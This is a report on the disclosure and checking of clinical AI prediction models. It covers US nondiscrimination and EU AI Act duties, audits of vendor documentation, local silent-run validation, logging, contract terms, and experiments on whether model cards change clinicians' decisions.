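HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter to providers, explains that race will attract more scrutiny under the rule than age, which more often has a clinical purpose and may need little mitigation. Its example for race is the old kidney function equation, which adjusted for race. A hospital could switch to the version without race, or make sure that the adjustment doesn't lead to fewer referrals and transplant listings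 for patients recorded as Black.

#### Why the duty depends on the vendor

A hospital can't identify tools that use race or sex unless it knows their inputs, and the rule gives it no power to make a vendor disclose them. The rule applies to the vendor only if the vendor itself receives federal assistance. HTI-1 used to fill part of this gap, because its one item on inputs covered many of the same characteristics.

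The letter suggests that hospitals get the information by reading published research, consulting registries of AI tools, and asking vendors about the input variables. A hospital could require its purchasing staff to ask before every purchase, and could prefer vendors that answer. In judging whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable, the office may consider the hospital's size and resources, what information was available, whether the hospital had customized the tool, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools.

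The office may also consider whether the developer had told the hospital about the inputs. This does not make it safer for a hospital to avoid asking, since the rule requires it to make efforts, and asking the vendor is the easiest of these.

If the vendor refuses to answer, the letter suggests testing whether the output varies with the characteristic. Staff could enter an invented patient twice, changing only the recorded sex. If the risk moves from 14% to 17%, the model uses sex. If the risk stays the same, the model might still use sex, but only for older patients or those with a particular disease, so staff would need to test many different patients. The test also requires a copy of the software that accepts invented data.

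Proxies for race, such as insurance type, are a larger gap because they don't "measure" race in the ordinary sense. A model that uses them instead of race probably falls outside the duty to identify, though the general prohibition still covers its use. The wording therefore gives a hospital little reason to ask for anything on the list beyond the race field.

#### Whether the duty still stands

Section 92.210 is still in force on the official record. A federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation in October 2025, but only insofar as they expanded sex discrimination to include gender identity. In a notice published in June (Federal Register, 2026), HHS lists the affected provisions, which do not include Section 92.210, and confirms that the rest of the regulation remains in force.

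A second change may weaken the rule indirectly. In July 2026 HHS ended "disparate-impact" liability under Title VI, the older civil rights law on race, color and national origin. This liability had meant that a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effects. HHS will now act only against intentional discrimination, although it may treat statistical disparities as evidence of intent. HHS didn't explain in the announcement how this affects Section 1557. But Section 1557's grounds of race, color and national origin come from Title VI, so a hospital accused of discrimination over a biased model could argue that it never intended the bias.

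That argument would be strongest for proxies and for models that make more errors in one group. It would be weaker for a model that takes race as an input, since the model treats two otherwise identical patients differently because of race. The change doesn't affect Title VI's counterparts for sex, age and disability.

The Center for Reproductive Rights' *Trump Administration Releases the Long Overdue 2026 Unified Agenda* reports that HHS plans to propose a new rule on Section 1557, which the Center expects to concern sex discrimination. The office has also withdrawn several of its guidance documents since it sent the 2025 letter. Hospitals must still comply with the regulation with or without that letter, which was only advice.

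### Article 13 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places the disclosure duty on the developer, which it calls the "provider". Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear to the "deployer", in this case the hospital. Medical software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an independent body must assess the device before sale.

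Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls at least into class IIa, and devices in that class need that outside assessment. Most clinical prediction models sold for use with individual patients will therefore count as high-risk.

The same regulation already requires instructions for use. Article 13 adds to them.

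| Subject | Device regulation | Added by Article 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Intended purpose, patient groups, users, contraindications | Foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Inputs and data | No item specific to prediction models | Specifications for the input data, or other relevant information about the training, validation and test data, "when appropriate" |
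| Performance | Performance characteristics and expected clinical benefits | Accuracy and its metrics, circumstances that may affect it, and, when appropriate, results for particular groups |
| Output | Information the user needs to use the device properly | Help with interpreting the output, and measures for human oversight |
| Upkeep | Maintenance, and the date of the latest instructions | Changes planned in advance, expected lifetime, software updates |

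The AI Act lets the manufacturer combine the required information with its device documents instead of writing a second set of instructions. The body that assesses the device checks compliance with the AI Act and the medical device rules in one procedure.

The wording on inputs is loose. "Specifications for the input data" seems to cover units, time windows and missing values, which a hospital's technical staff need. But a provider could argue that the "or" makes a description of the training data enough, and that "when appropriate" permits it to give neither. The best argument for a full list of input specifications is the article's general requirement that deployers be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

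#### The postponed dates

Article 13 of the Act was originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to August 2, 2028. For systems that the Act lists as high-risk in their own right, including software for triaging emergency patients, the agreement moved the date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

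On either timetable, Article 13 does not yet bind device manufacturers in December 2026. Older products may remain exempt for longer, since the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the starting date. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, where Article 13 would no longer apply to them directly. A hospital signing a five-year contract now would do better to write the Article 13 items into it than to wait for the law.

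### One readmission score, four sets of duties

Suppose a vendor of certified record software includes a score for a patient's risk of returning to the hospital within 30 days of discharge. Its inputs are age, sex, diagnoses, laboratory results, earlier admissions and insurance type. A discharge nurse uses the score to decide who gets a home visit.

**FDA's rules** apply to the vendor, but how they apply is uncertain. The diagnoses and laboratory results are ordinary medical information, but the vendor would have to argue that insurance type is relevant to care. A single percentage probably fails the third criterion, as the transplant score does, so the vendor would depend on enforcement discretion. It would then have to disclose the inputs, data and test results in enough detail for the nurse to review the basis of the score.

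FDA's examples give mixed guidance on urgency. The agency regulates a tool that predicts hospitalization for heart failure from measurements such as daily heart rate, but does not intend to regulate the 90-day transplant score. The readmission score's 30-day period falls between the 24 hours of the cardiovascular example and those 90 days. But the nurse has time to think before a home visit the following week, so the readmission score looks closer to the transplant score. If the hospital used the readmission score only to forecast how many beds it will need, the score might count as administrative software, which the 2016 law also excludes from the device definition.

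**The certification rule** also applies to the vendor, but only until December 28, 2026, when HTI-5 removes the duty to maintain the source attributes.

Section 1557 requires the hospital to identify age and sex as inputs, and probably disability, because the inputs include diagnoses. The hospital should then check, for example, whether disabled patients who later returned to the hospital had been offered home visits as often as other patients who returned. The duty to identify doesn't cover insurance type, but the hospital should check it the same way because it may be a proxy for race. The rule doesn't require the vendor to answer the hospital's questions.

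**European law** would apply if the vendor sold the same score to a hospital in the Netherlands. The score is probably a medical device of class IIa or higher if the vendor intends it to guide the care of individual patients. The vendor must already supply the device instructions, and under the agreed timetable it would have to add the Article 13 information from August 2028. From then on, the Dutch hospital would have to follow those instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the score, and monitor how it performs.

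| | US vendor | US hospital | Vendor selling in the EU | EU hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must disclose inputs in December 2026? | Source attributes until December 28; otherwise only to stay outside FDA's device rules | No, but must make reasonable efforts to find out whether they measure protected characteristics | No specific duty yet | No |
| Later change | No certification duty after December 28 | HHS plans a new Section 1557 proposal | Article 13, under the agreed timetable from August 2028 | Duties as a deployer from the same date |

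## Checking a supplied model card before and after purchase

None of these laws guarantees that a card is complete or correct, so the hospital that receives one has to check it. In audits, vendors' documents usually described a model's purpose but left out much of what a buyer would need to test it.

### What auditors found in real documents

The most detailed audit is *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022), which examined the "model briefs" that Epic writes for its customers. It covered the briefs for 12 widely adopted models as of March 2021, including the first sepsis model. The audit combined the items in 15 reporting guidelines, including the original model card and Duke's Model Facts label, into a list of 220 distinct items. Four reviewers marked each item as reported, not reported or not applicable,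 and a fifth settled disagreements. The median brief reported 39% of the applicable items, and the best reported 47%.

The reviewers gave credit when in doubt, even accepting a suggestion to contact a support representative as a description of how to test the model in a new setting. Still, 39% is a poor guide to quality, and the results for individual items are more useful, because the 220 items include 28 performance measures and no hospital needs them all.

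| Item | Briefs that reported it |
|---|---|
| How clinicians should use the model | 12 of 12 |
| AUROC | 12 of 12 |
| How the developer handled missing data | 6 of 12 |
| Sensitivity | 5 of 12 |
| Version of the model | 5 of 11 |
| External validation | 4 of 12 |
| Specificity | 1 of 12 |
| Amount of missing data | 1 of 12 |
| Confidence intervals | 0 of 12 |
| Calibration plot | 0 of 12 |

Seven of these briefs gave no sensitivity, so a hospital could not have used them to redo the prevalence calculation for its own patients. The table is now out of date, because Epic added confidence intervals, its method for filling in missing values, and more detail about its algorithms after Lu and colleagues released a preprint.

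Auditors of medical devices have mostly read the summaries that FDA publishes after authorization. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways* counted 1,614 entries on FDA's list of AI devices in October 2026. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* checked the 168 devices from 2024 and found that 15.5% of summaries gave the patients' race or ethnicity, and fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity. The earlier *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found worse reporting, with no demographic description of the test patients for 95.5% of devices.

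*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract facts from 1,227 summaries. The model's count of test sites matched that of human readers for 82% of the devices compared. The share of summaries mentioning more than one test site rose from 20% to over 50%, but the share with a prospective test, which collects its data after the study begins, stayed near 10%. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), searched a trial registry and a database of medical papers for evidence on every AI device authorized by December 5, 2025. HealthDay reports that 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial, and that three studies measured outcomes such as death or readmission. Part of the search was automated, so it may have missed papers that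 use a different product name.

European documents are no more complete. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* used 55 questions to assess the public documents of 14 radiology products approved for sale in Europe, scoring each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. The products scored from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. The documents for all 14 products specified the input data, but only five disclosed where the training data came from, and three disclosed the years. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *Study flags evidence gaps in AI eye imaging devices* describes a review of 36 approved eye-care tools in Europe, Australia and the United States. The review found no peer-reviewed data on accuracy or outcomes for 19% of them.

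A vendor may already have a figure that is missing from the public documents, because manufacturers submit more to FDA than the agency publishes, as Lui and Wang (2026) point out in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*. In *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness*, direct answers to a similar questionnaire about three medical AI tools scored 59% to 67%, higher than most of the 14 European products. Three tools are too few for a firm comparison, and business constraints left some answers incomplete, but asking a vendor for the missing information takes little effort.

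### Six checks before the model goes live

| Check | What staff do | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Compare the card with the hospital's own short list and send the vendor the open questions | No full input list, or no sensitivity at a stated threshold |
| Inputs | Find the local field for each input; count how often it has a value, how soon and in what unit | Local staff rarely record an important input |
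| Patients | Apply the card's entry rules to a year of local records; compare ages, illnesses and prevalence | The intended patients fall outside those rules |
| Silent run | Let the model score current patients without showing anyone the scores | Results far below those on the card |
| Threshold | Count true and false alerts at several thresholds | Staff can't handle the alerts at any useful threshold |
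| Approval | Record who approved which version, on what evidence and until when | Nobody will sign |

Doing the checks in this order saves work because the first three need only documents and past records, while a later silent run needs a working connection to the live record. The silent run can reveal faults that don't show up in past records, such as a result stamped with the time of the blood draw even though the laboratory released it two hours later.

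*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar sequence at the University Hospital of Bern for BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care. The hospital had changed its data system in 2024, so the team had to remap the model's inputs. They tested the model on past patients from the new system, then ran it silently for a short time before clinicians saw any alerts.

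The length of a silent run should depend on the number of cases. A hospital with 5,000 eligible patients a quarter and a sepsis prevalence of 4% would reach the 200 cases needed for a calibration curve in three months. One with 500 eligible patients a month and a prevalence of 2% would need 20 months, by which time the vendor may have replaced the model. That hospital can still trace the inputs thoroughly, and may learn more from doing so than from a silent run with 30 cases.

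### A lactate result that arrives too late

The invented sepsis model from the discussion of inputs shows how tracing works. It assumes a lactate of 1.0 mmol/L when there is no result, and triggers an alert at a risk of 15%. Suppose that nurses at the vendor's development hospitals drew lactate on arrival, and 80% of patients with sepsis had a result within an hour. At the hospital that is buying the model, doctors order the test only after examining the patient, and the share is 40%. (These figures and those in the rest of the example are invented.)

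A patient arrives with a heart rate of 120 and a true lactate of 4.0.

| What the record contains | Lactate the model uses | Risk | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate and lactate result | 4.0 | 21.4% | Yes |
| Heart rate only | 1.0, assumed | 5.7% | No |
| Heart rate and an antibiotic order | 1.0, assumed | 16.8% | Yes |

The patient is equally ill in all three rows. The alert would usually come within the hour at the vendor's hospitals, but at the buyer's hospital it would often come only when a doctor who already suspected sepsis ordered antibiotics.

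An informatics nurse can find this problem before anyone installs the software by counting how many of last year's sepsis patients had a lactate result within an hour of arrival. The vendor's file should contain the matching figure. If it doesn't, the nurse's first question to the vendor should be what that figure is.

The hospital can then estimate the damage. Suppose that the vendor reports a sensitivity of 70% for patients with a timely lactate result and 30% for the others:

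> vendor's hospitals: 0.80 × 70% + 0.20 × 30% = 62%
>
> buyer's hospital: 0.40 × 70% + 0.60 × 30% = 46%

A silent run tests the estimate. Suppose 80 of 200 patients with sepsis had a timely lactate result, and the model flagged 56 of them (70%) but only 36 of the other 120 (30%), for an overall sensitivity of 46%. A real run would rarely match the estimate this closely, because doctors tend to test the sickest patients first, so the untested patients at the two sites may differ. The overall sensitivity would show that something was wrong, but only the comparison of patients with and without a result would suggest that missing lactate results were the cause.

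BEACON had a similar fault. As the time since a patient's last lactate test grew from under 2 hours to over 22, the average risk score fell from 0.18 to 0.01, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. A doctor could easily have read the falling score as a sign of recovery. BEACON's developers had foreseen the problem and tested for it, but found only a minor effect. Noori and colleagues explain that the test left out the moments when blood pressure or lactate was missing, which is when the fault appears. A card based on that test would have reassured the buyer, so a hospital should ask which patients the vendor excluded from any test of missing data.

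### Choosing the threshold and recording the approval

The silent run also shows what each threshold would cost. In the invented example, 5,000 patients over 90 days might give these results:

| Threshold | Sepsis cases flagged, of 200 | False alerts | Alerts a day | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 92 | 500 | 6.6 | 16% |
| 10% | 124 | 1,050 | 13.0 | 11% |

Lowering the threshold to 10% would catch 32 more cases but add 550 false alerts, or about 17 for each extra case. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who answers the alerts and what else they have to do, so the clinical lead should choose the threshold with the nurses rather than accept the vendor's default.

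The lower threshold would still not help the patient whose risk stood at 5.7%, but drawing lactate on arrival would. A simpler measure is to add a line beside the score, such as "No lactate result: this score may be too low." If the hospital changes its testing, it needs another silent run, because the number of alerts will change too.

Someone then has to approve the result. In a 2024 American Hospital Association survey, which ONC analyzed, 74% of hospitals that used predictive models held more than one group accountable for evaluating them. Two thirds named a special committee and 60% named department leaders. Shared responsibility can bring in more expertise, but each group may assume that another has done the checking. The approval record should therefore include one person's name, along with the model version, the threshold, the silent-run results, the questions the vendor has not answered,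 and the approval's expiry date.

### Keeping the card current

*Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery* recommends updating the card after every approved software change. Changes at the hospital can also make a card wrong, even when the vendor has not changed the software.

| Change | Who should report it | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|
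| New model version | Vendor | Repeats the silent run before switching; keeps the old card in the library |
| New unit, test method or turnaround time for an input | Laboratory manager | Traces that input again |
| New ward, or more transfers from other hospitals | Clinical lead | Compares the patients again |
| New alert threshold | AI committee | Corrects the notice beside the score the same day |
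| No known change | Calendar reminder | Reviews the card once a year |

Some devices can change without a new FDA review because the agency lets manufacturers describe future updates in advance in a predetermined change control plan. Of the 168 summaries from 2024, 16.7% reported such a plan. A hospital should ask whether its product has one and how the hospital would hear about an update. Lui and Wang suggest that public summaries can leave it unclear who should monitor a device after authorization and respond to problems.

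Clinicians need to hear about a change from someone who knows their work, usually the clinical lead. The message should come before the change and describe what they will notice, because a version number means little to them. It could be a short notice such as "From Monday, expect about twice as many sepsis alerts, and more of them will be false."

Slow changes are harder to spot. The Bern team used a cumulative sum, which adds up small deviations until they become convincing:

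> new total = old total + this month's figure − usual figure − allowance (or 0, if that is negative)

Suppose that 85% of scored patients usually have no lactate result, and that the monthly figure normally varies by about 1 point. Bern's settings would make the allowance half of that variation (0.5 points) and the warning level four times it (4 points). Monthly figures of 86%, 87%, 87% and 88% would bring the total to 0.5, 2, 3.5 and 6, passing the warning level in the fourth month. A single month at 88% would add only 2.5 and raise no warning. Bern applied the method to the difference in BEACON's AUROC between men and women. The total briefly crossed the warning level in early 2026, probably because some patient groups were small. Such a warning calls for a closer look before anyone switches the model off.

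### What MedLog records at each use

A card can state that a model uses lactate, but it can't show whether the model had a lactate value for a particular patient at 3:10 in the morning. Noori and colleagues propose a standard log, MedLog, that creates a record each time a model runs. Each record has nine fields, filled in here for the invented patient:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Header | 3:10 a.m., record number, server |
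| Model | Sepsis model, version 1.3, with a link to its card |
| User | Automatic hourly run |
| Target | The patient's record number |
| Inputs | Heart rate 120; no lactate result; no antibiotic order |
| Internal artifacts | Contribution of each input to the score |
| Output | Risk 5.7%, no alert |
| Outcome | Sepsis diagnosed at 9:00 a.m. |
| Feedback | "Looked septic on arrival" |

With a few thousand such records, staff could find every missed case that lacked a lactate result, even if nobody had suspected the problem.

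Four trial deployments produced findings of this sort. In Bern, 223,840 records from 212 patients confirmed the clinicians' complaint about alarms just after admission. The first hour accounted for 16.5% of all alarms, when doctors were already at the bedside, so the hospital stopped sending those. In New York, the trial covered 2.9 million records from an Epic model that predicts missed appointments. The model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the records, so an overall performance figure would have hidden the error.

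The other two deployments were much smaller. One covered 15 tetanus patients in Vietnam, and the other covered 60 patients in San Diego, where a language model answered questions for sepsis quality reports.

Logs contain sensitive data about patients and about clinicians' behavior, and an attacker could use detailed ones to reconstruct parts of a model. Noori and colleagues suggest storing pointers to the data instead of copies, keeping full detail only for a sample or for risky cases, and starting with as few as three fields (header, model and output) where resources are short. Those three would not be enough for the lactate problem because they leave out the inputs. A hospital also needs somebody with time to study the log.

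### How many hospitals test models themselves

Local testing has become more common. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own organization's data, and 44% for bias. In the 2024 survey, 82% had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias. 71% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, and 57% for bias.

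Hospitals differ widely around these averages. The next table gives the share of hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models in 2024, according to ONC. Critical access hospitals are small and mostly remote, with fewer than 25 beds.

| Hospitals | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
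| Critical access | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| All others | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Customers of the leading record vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customers of other vendors | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Hospitals reported these figures themselves, usually through the chief information officer, and about half of those invited took part. The survey question covered tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a member of a large system could answer yes because of a test at a sister hospital. The sepsis model's results varied so much between sites that a test at one hospital may not show how well a model works at another. The question's wording could also explain some of the gap between independent hospitals and system members.

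Some hospitals don't even know whom to ask for a card, because they are unsure who developed their models. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, found that the share of hospitals in this position rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024.

Money explains part of the difference. In a survey of 182 hospital leaders, small hospitals planned to spend a median of 2.3% of their 2026 IT quality or safety budgets on AI governance and safety, compared with 6.8% at large systems (Advisory Board, 2025). The figures are only a rough guide because a market research firm ran the survey. But small hospitals also have smaller budgets to begin with, so the amount they set aside may not pay for even one analyst.

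### Contract terms that could replace the federal duty

The handbook chapter *ONC HTI-1* says that a vendor who withholds the source attributes is breaking certification rules. Hospitals can't use that argument after the repeal, so the contract will have to require the vendor to disclose them. Contracts for many products should have required this already, because the federal rule didn't cover third-party models that a hospital bought separately. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 68% of hospitals using predictive models in 2025 had some from third-party developers.

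| Term | What it gives the hospital |
|---|---|
| A full card before signing, with the unit, time window and missing-value rule for every input | The means to trace inputs, which the 31 attributes never provided |
| A silent run before payments begin | A chance to withdraw cheaply |
| Export of every score with the inputs behind it | Data for local tests and a log |
| 60 days' notice of a new version, with an updated card | Time to repeat the tests |
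| Answers about inputs that measure race, sex, age or disability | Information for the hospital's duty under Section 1557 |
| Permission to share test results with other hospitals | Evidence for those that can't run their own tests |
| A right to end the contract if the card is materially wrong | A reason for the vendor to keep it accurate |

Black Book Research's *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates* also recommends audit rights in all vendor agreements. Vendors will object to some of these terms, because a company with hundreds of customers can't easily give each one a different notice period or keep old versions running indefinitely, and it will want to keep the model's weights confidential. A standard notice period and a confidentiality clause would address most of these objections, and the buyer would still get the model card.

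Small hospitals will struggle to get even standard terms. An independent hospital brings a record vendor little revenue, and it can't credibly threaten to leave, because it wouldn't make sense to replace a record system just to get a better model card for sepsis prediction. It may also lack the staff to use the terms it does win, such as audit rights.

A small hospital can gain some bargaining power by buying jointly with other hospitals or by asking for the terms a larger customer has already obtained. Audits by outside researchers can also help. After the audit by Lu and colleagues, Epic changed the documents it writes for customers in general, so hospitals that had never complained could benefit. But no one has a duty to repeat such audits. A small hospital that can get only two terms should choose the full input list and notice of new versions, because an informatics nurse can use both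 without a statistician.

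## Testing whether disclosure changes clinical decisions

Obtaining a model card, tracing its inputs and keeping it current are worth the effort only if the card helps someone make a better decision. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on how clinicians respond to a model's output and to explanations of that output, but far fewer on how they respond to information about the model as a whole.

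### Five outcomes a study can measure

A model card helps at the bedside only if a clinician opens it, understands it, and then uses the model more sensibly than before. Researchers can measure each of these steps, but many measure trust instead because they can do that with a questionnaire.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the card | Software logs, eye tracking | Whether the reader took anything in |
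| Understanding it | Questions such as "What does a low score mean before the blood count is back?" | Whether the reader remembers it on a busy shift |
| Trust | Questionnaires | Whether the model deserves the trust |
| Appropriate reliance | Decisions when the model is right, compared with decisions when it is wrong | Whether patients benefit |
| Patient outcomes | Time to treatment, complications, deaths | Whether the card or something else made the difference |

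Most clinicians may never open the model card. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* surveyed doctors in training about a "sepsis advisor" that they could open from a sepsis alert. Of the 80 who knew about the alert, 9 had ever used the advisor, and 23 didn't know they could open it from there. The advisor is not a model card, but a card behind a similar link could easily be used as little.

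A low opening rate also makes any benefit hard to detect. If a card leads to 4 more correct decisions per 100 among the clinicians who read it, but only 9 in 80 open it, the gain across all clinicians is 0.45 per 100. A trial would then need roughly 80 times as many decisions to detect the gain as it would if every clinician opened the card. A trial may therefore find no effect because few clinicians followed the link to the card, even if the card helps those who read it.

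Logs can show that a window was open, but not whether the doctor looked at it. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a study that tracked where doctors looked as they assessed six simulated intensive care patients with sepsis and then prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. Some of the AI recommendations they received were unsafe. Researchers could use the same method to check whether a doctor looked at a warning before deciding.

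### Why more trust can mean worse decisions

An invented example shows why trust is a poor measure. A model gives an output in 100 cases and is right in 80. The table compares clinicians who have no card, an informative card, or a merely reassuring card.

| | No card | Informative card | Reassuring card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed, of 80 | 72 | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs followed, of 20 | 14 | 8 | 19 |
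| All outputs followed | 86 | 78 | 95 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 82 | 77 |

> correct decisions = right outputs followed + wrong outputs overridden

With the informative card, clinicians follow the model 8 fewer times and make 4 more correct decisions than they do without a card. A trust questionnaire would probably show a decline, so a researcher who wanted trust to rise would call the card a failure. The same researcher would call the reassuring card a success, although it leads to one more error than no card. Without a card, clinicians make fewer than the 80 correct decisions they would have made by following every output.

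The informative card has a cost. It makes clinicians override 2 more right outputs, so whether it helps overall depends on how often the model is wrong. In this example, the share of wrong outputs that clinicians follow falls by 30 percentage points (from 70% to 40%), and the share of right outputs by 2.5 points (from 90% to 87.5%):

> change per 100 decisions = 30 × share of outputs that are wrong − 2.5 × share that are right

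If 20 of a model's 100 outputs are wrong, the card leads clinicians to make 6 more correct decisions when the model is wrong and 2 fewer when it is right, a net gain of 4. If only 5 are wrong, the gain is 1.5 and the loss 2.4, a net loss of about one. The card would reduce the number of correct decisions for any model that is right more than about 92% of the time, so a study should report clinicians' responses to right and wrong outputs separately.

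The calculation assumes that a clinician who overrides a wrong output then makes the correct decision. That is reasonable with only two choices, such as whether or not to examine a patient for sepsis now, but with several possible diagnoses, a clinician can reject a wrong one and choose another wrong one. The calculation also counts all errors equally, although missing a case of sepsis is usually worse than examining a patient needlessly.

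### Experiments on information about the model

A literature search found no experiment that gave clinicians a complete model card or facts label and measured whether their decisions improved. It also found none that tested the effect of disclosing only the input variables or only the development population. The search may have missed studies, but recent proposals for new formats, such as *SMART* and the mental-health label by Moon and colleagues, don't mention such an experiment.

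Sendak and colleagues call their article on Duke's Model Facts label a "perspective", and it reports no test of whether such labels improve trust calibration, meaning how well people's trust matches what a model can do. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a paper on how people cooperate with AI in answering questions, nevertheless cites the article as showing that the labels improve calibration.

#### The survey of 420 physicians

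The closest thing to a direct test is a survey experiment with 420 US specialists in family and internal medicine. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) presented an imaginary tool called MedAssist that gave advice about a 33-year-old woman. Some physicians decided whether to prescribe her an antidepressant, and others decided whether to refer her for an assessment of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

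The researchers randomly assigned each physician a five- or ten-sentence description of the tool. Both versions covered how to use the tool and which patient records it used to compute its score. The longer version added where the developers built and trained the tool, what data they used, and its AUROC.

The extra sentences had no significant effect on the physicians' confidence or on their view of whether the tool had improved care. They also made no difference to the physicians' views on using AI in practice or to their decisions. The largest of the three main effects was a rise of 0.14 points, on a five-point scale, in agreement with "I am confident in this decision". This was statistically significant before correction for testing three outcomes (p = 0.024) but not after (p = 0.072). Based on the p-value, the data are compatible with anything from practically no effect to a rise of about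 0.3 points.

Physicians who had already used AI or knew it well gave higher ratings, by 0.27 points for how much confidence the tool added to their decision and by 0.35 points for improved care. This experience was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may explain the gap.

This was a randomized experiment with practicing physicians, and the information was part of the scenario, so they didn't have to click on anything to find it. It is therefore fairly good evidence that a few sentences about training data and an AUROC do little to change physicians' attitudes. One reason may be that physicians find it hard to tell whether a given AUROC is good, as clinicians in the Dutch interviews did.

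As a test of model cards, it has several weaknesses:

- Both groups learned which records the tool used, so the experiment can't show what disclosing the inputs does.
- There was no correct answer, so the researchers could not tell whether the physicians relied on the tool appropriately.
- The main statistical tests looked only for a rise in confidence. If the longer description had made physicians more cautious about a doubtful tool, the tests would have counted that as no effect.
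- The added facts did not include any warning about when to ignore the tool.
- The researchers invited 10,000 physicians and stopped at 420 responses in January 2024. Those who answered may have been unusually interested in AI, and attitudes may have changed since then.

An earlier project, presented in April 2024, came even closer to the subject of model cards for sepsis. *Transparency in Clinical Decision Support* (Agha-Mir-Salim, 2024) was a talk on how the reporting of a model affects how relevant physicians find a sepsis prediction tool and whether they intend to use it. No results seem to have been published. Even if they are, physicians' stated intention to use a tool doesn't show whether they would use it well.

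#### Labels for patients and the public

Patients seem to respond more to this kind of information than physicians do. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu (2026) showed 340 US patients pairs of labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heart rhythm. Labels that mentioned regulatory approval, high performance, oversight by a health professional, or an advantage over usual care made patients 14% to 19% more likely to trust the device and 13% to 18% more likely to accept it. Information about data privacy had less effect.

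The patients had reason to prefer a device with high performance, but the experiment included no case in which the device was wrong. The results show which facts on a label are persuasive, and a developer could use these results to write the reassuring card from the invented example.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), a British experiment, compared people's judgments of an AI model with its actual performance. It showed 418 members of the public one of five introductions, then asked them to judge 15 of the model's predictions about skin lesions. One introduction had no examples, and three had examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or one of each. The fifth also warned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could change the prediction a great deal.

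Only the introduction with the warning reliably affected how closely people's judgments of single predictions matched the model's performance. People did not steadily improve over the 15 cases, and the set of cases they happened to see had a much larger effect than the introduction. The warning's effect is a modest argument for using space on model cards for specific limits instead of general descriptions. But the participants were not clinicians, and they only rated predictions and did not use them to treat patients.

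#### Telling clinicians how accurate a model is

In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, one group of participants saw performance figures, another part of a model card. The algorithm was a mock-up, and the researchers chose figures good enough for clinical use. Its advice was always correct, so anything that made people follow it more would have improved their results. The study therefore can't show whether the figures would also have led people to accept wrong advice.

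In *Using Machine Learning to Predict the Duration of Atrial Fibrillation*, two groups of cardiologists improved by similar amounts with a model's help. The researchers concluded that cardiologists tend to trust their own experience when the model disagrees with them, and that knowing the model is more accurate may not change their minds.

If clinicians receive no information about a model, they may assume it is reliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports experiments in which physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. Nobody had told them whether the system was validated or experimental, and the researchers think they probably assumed it was validated and error-free. A card stating "external validation: none" might correct that assumption, but the experiments did not include one.

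### Experiments on explanations of single predictions

Research on per-patient explanations is much more extensive. Its results don't transfer directly to model cards, but many of the experiments use cases with known answers, so they show how clinicians respond to wrong model outputs.

#### The 2023 study with biased models

In a randomized study published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians written descriptions of patients. Six of the cases came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. According to Miliard, in *JAMA research*, the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4% over the baseline when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by more than 11% when they saw the biased predictions, and image-based explanations did not prevent the drop.

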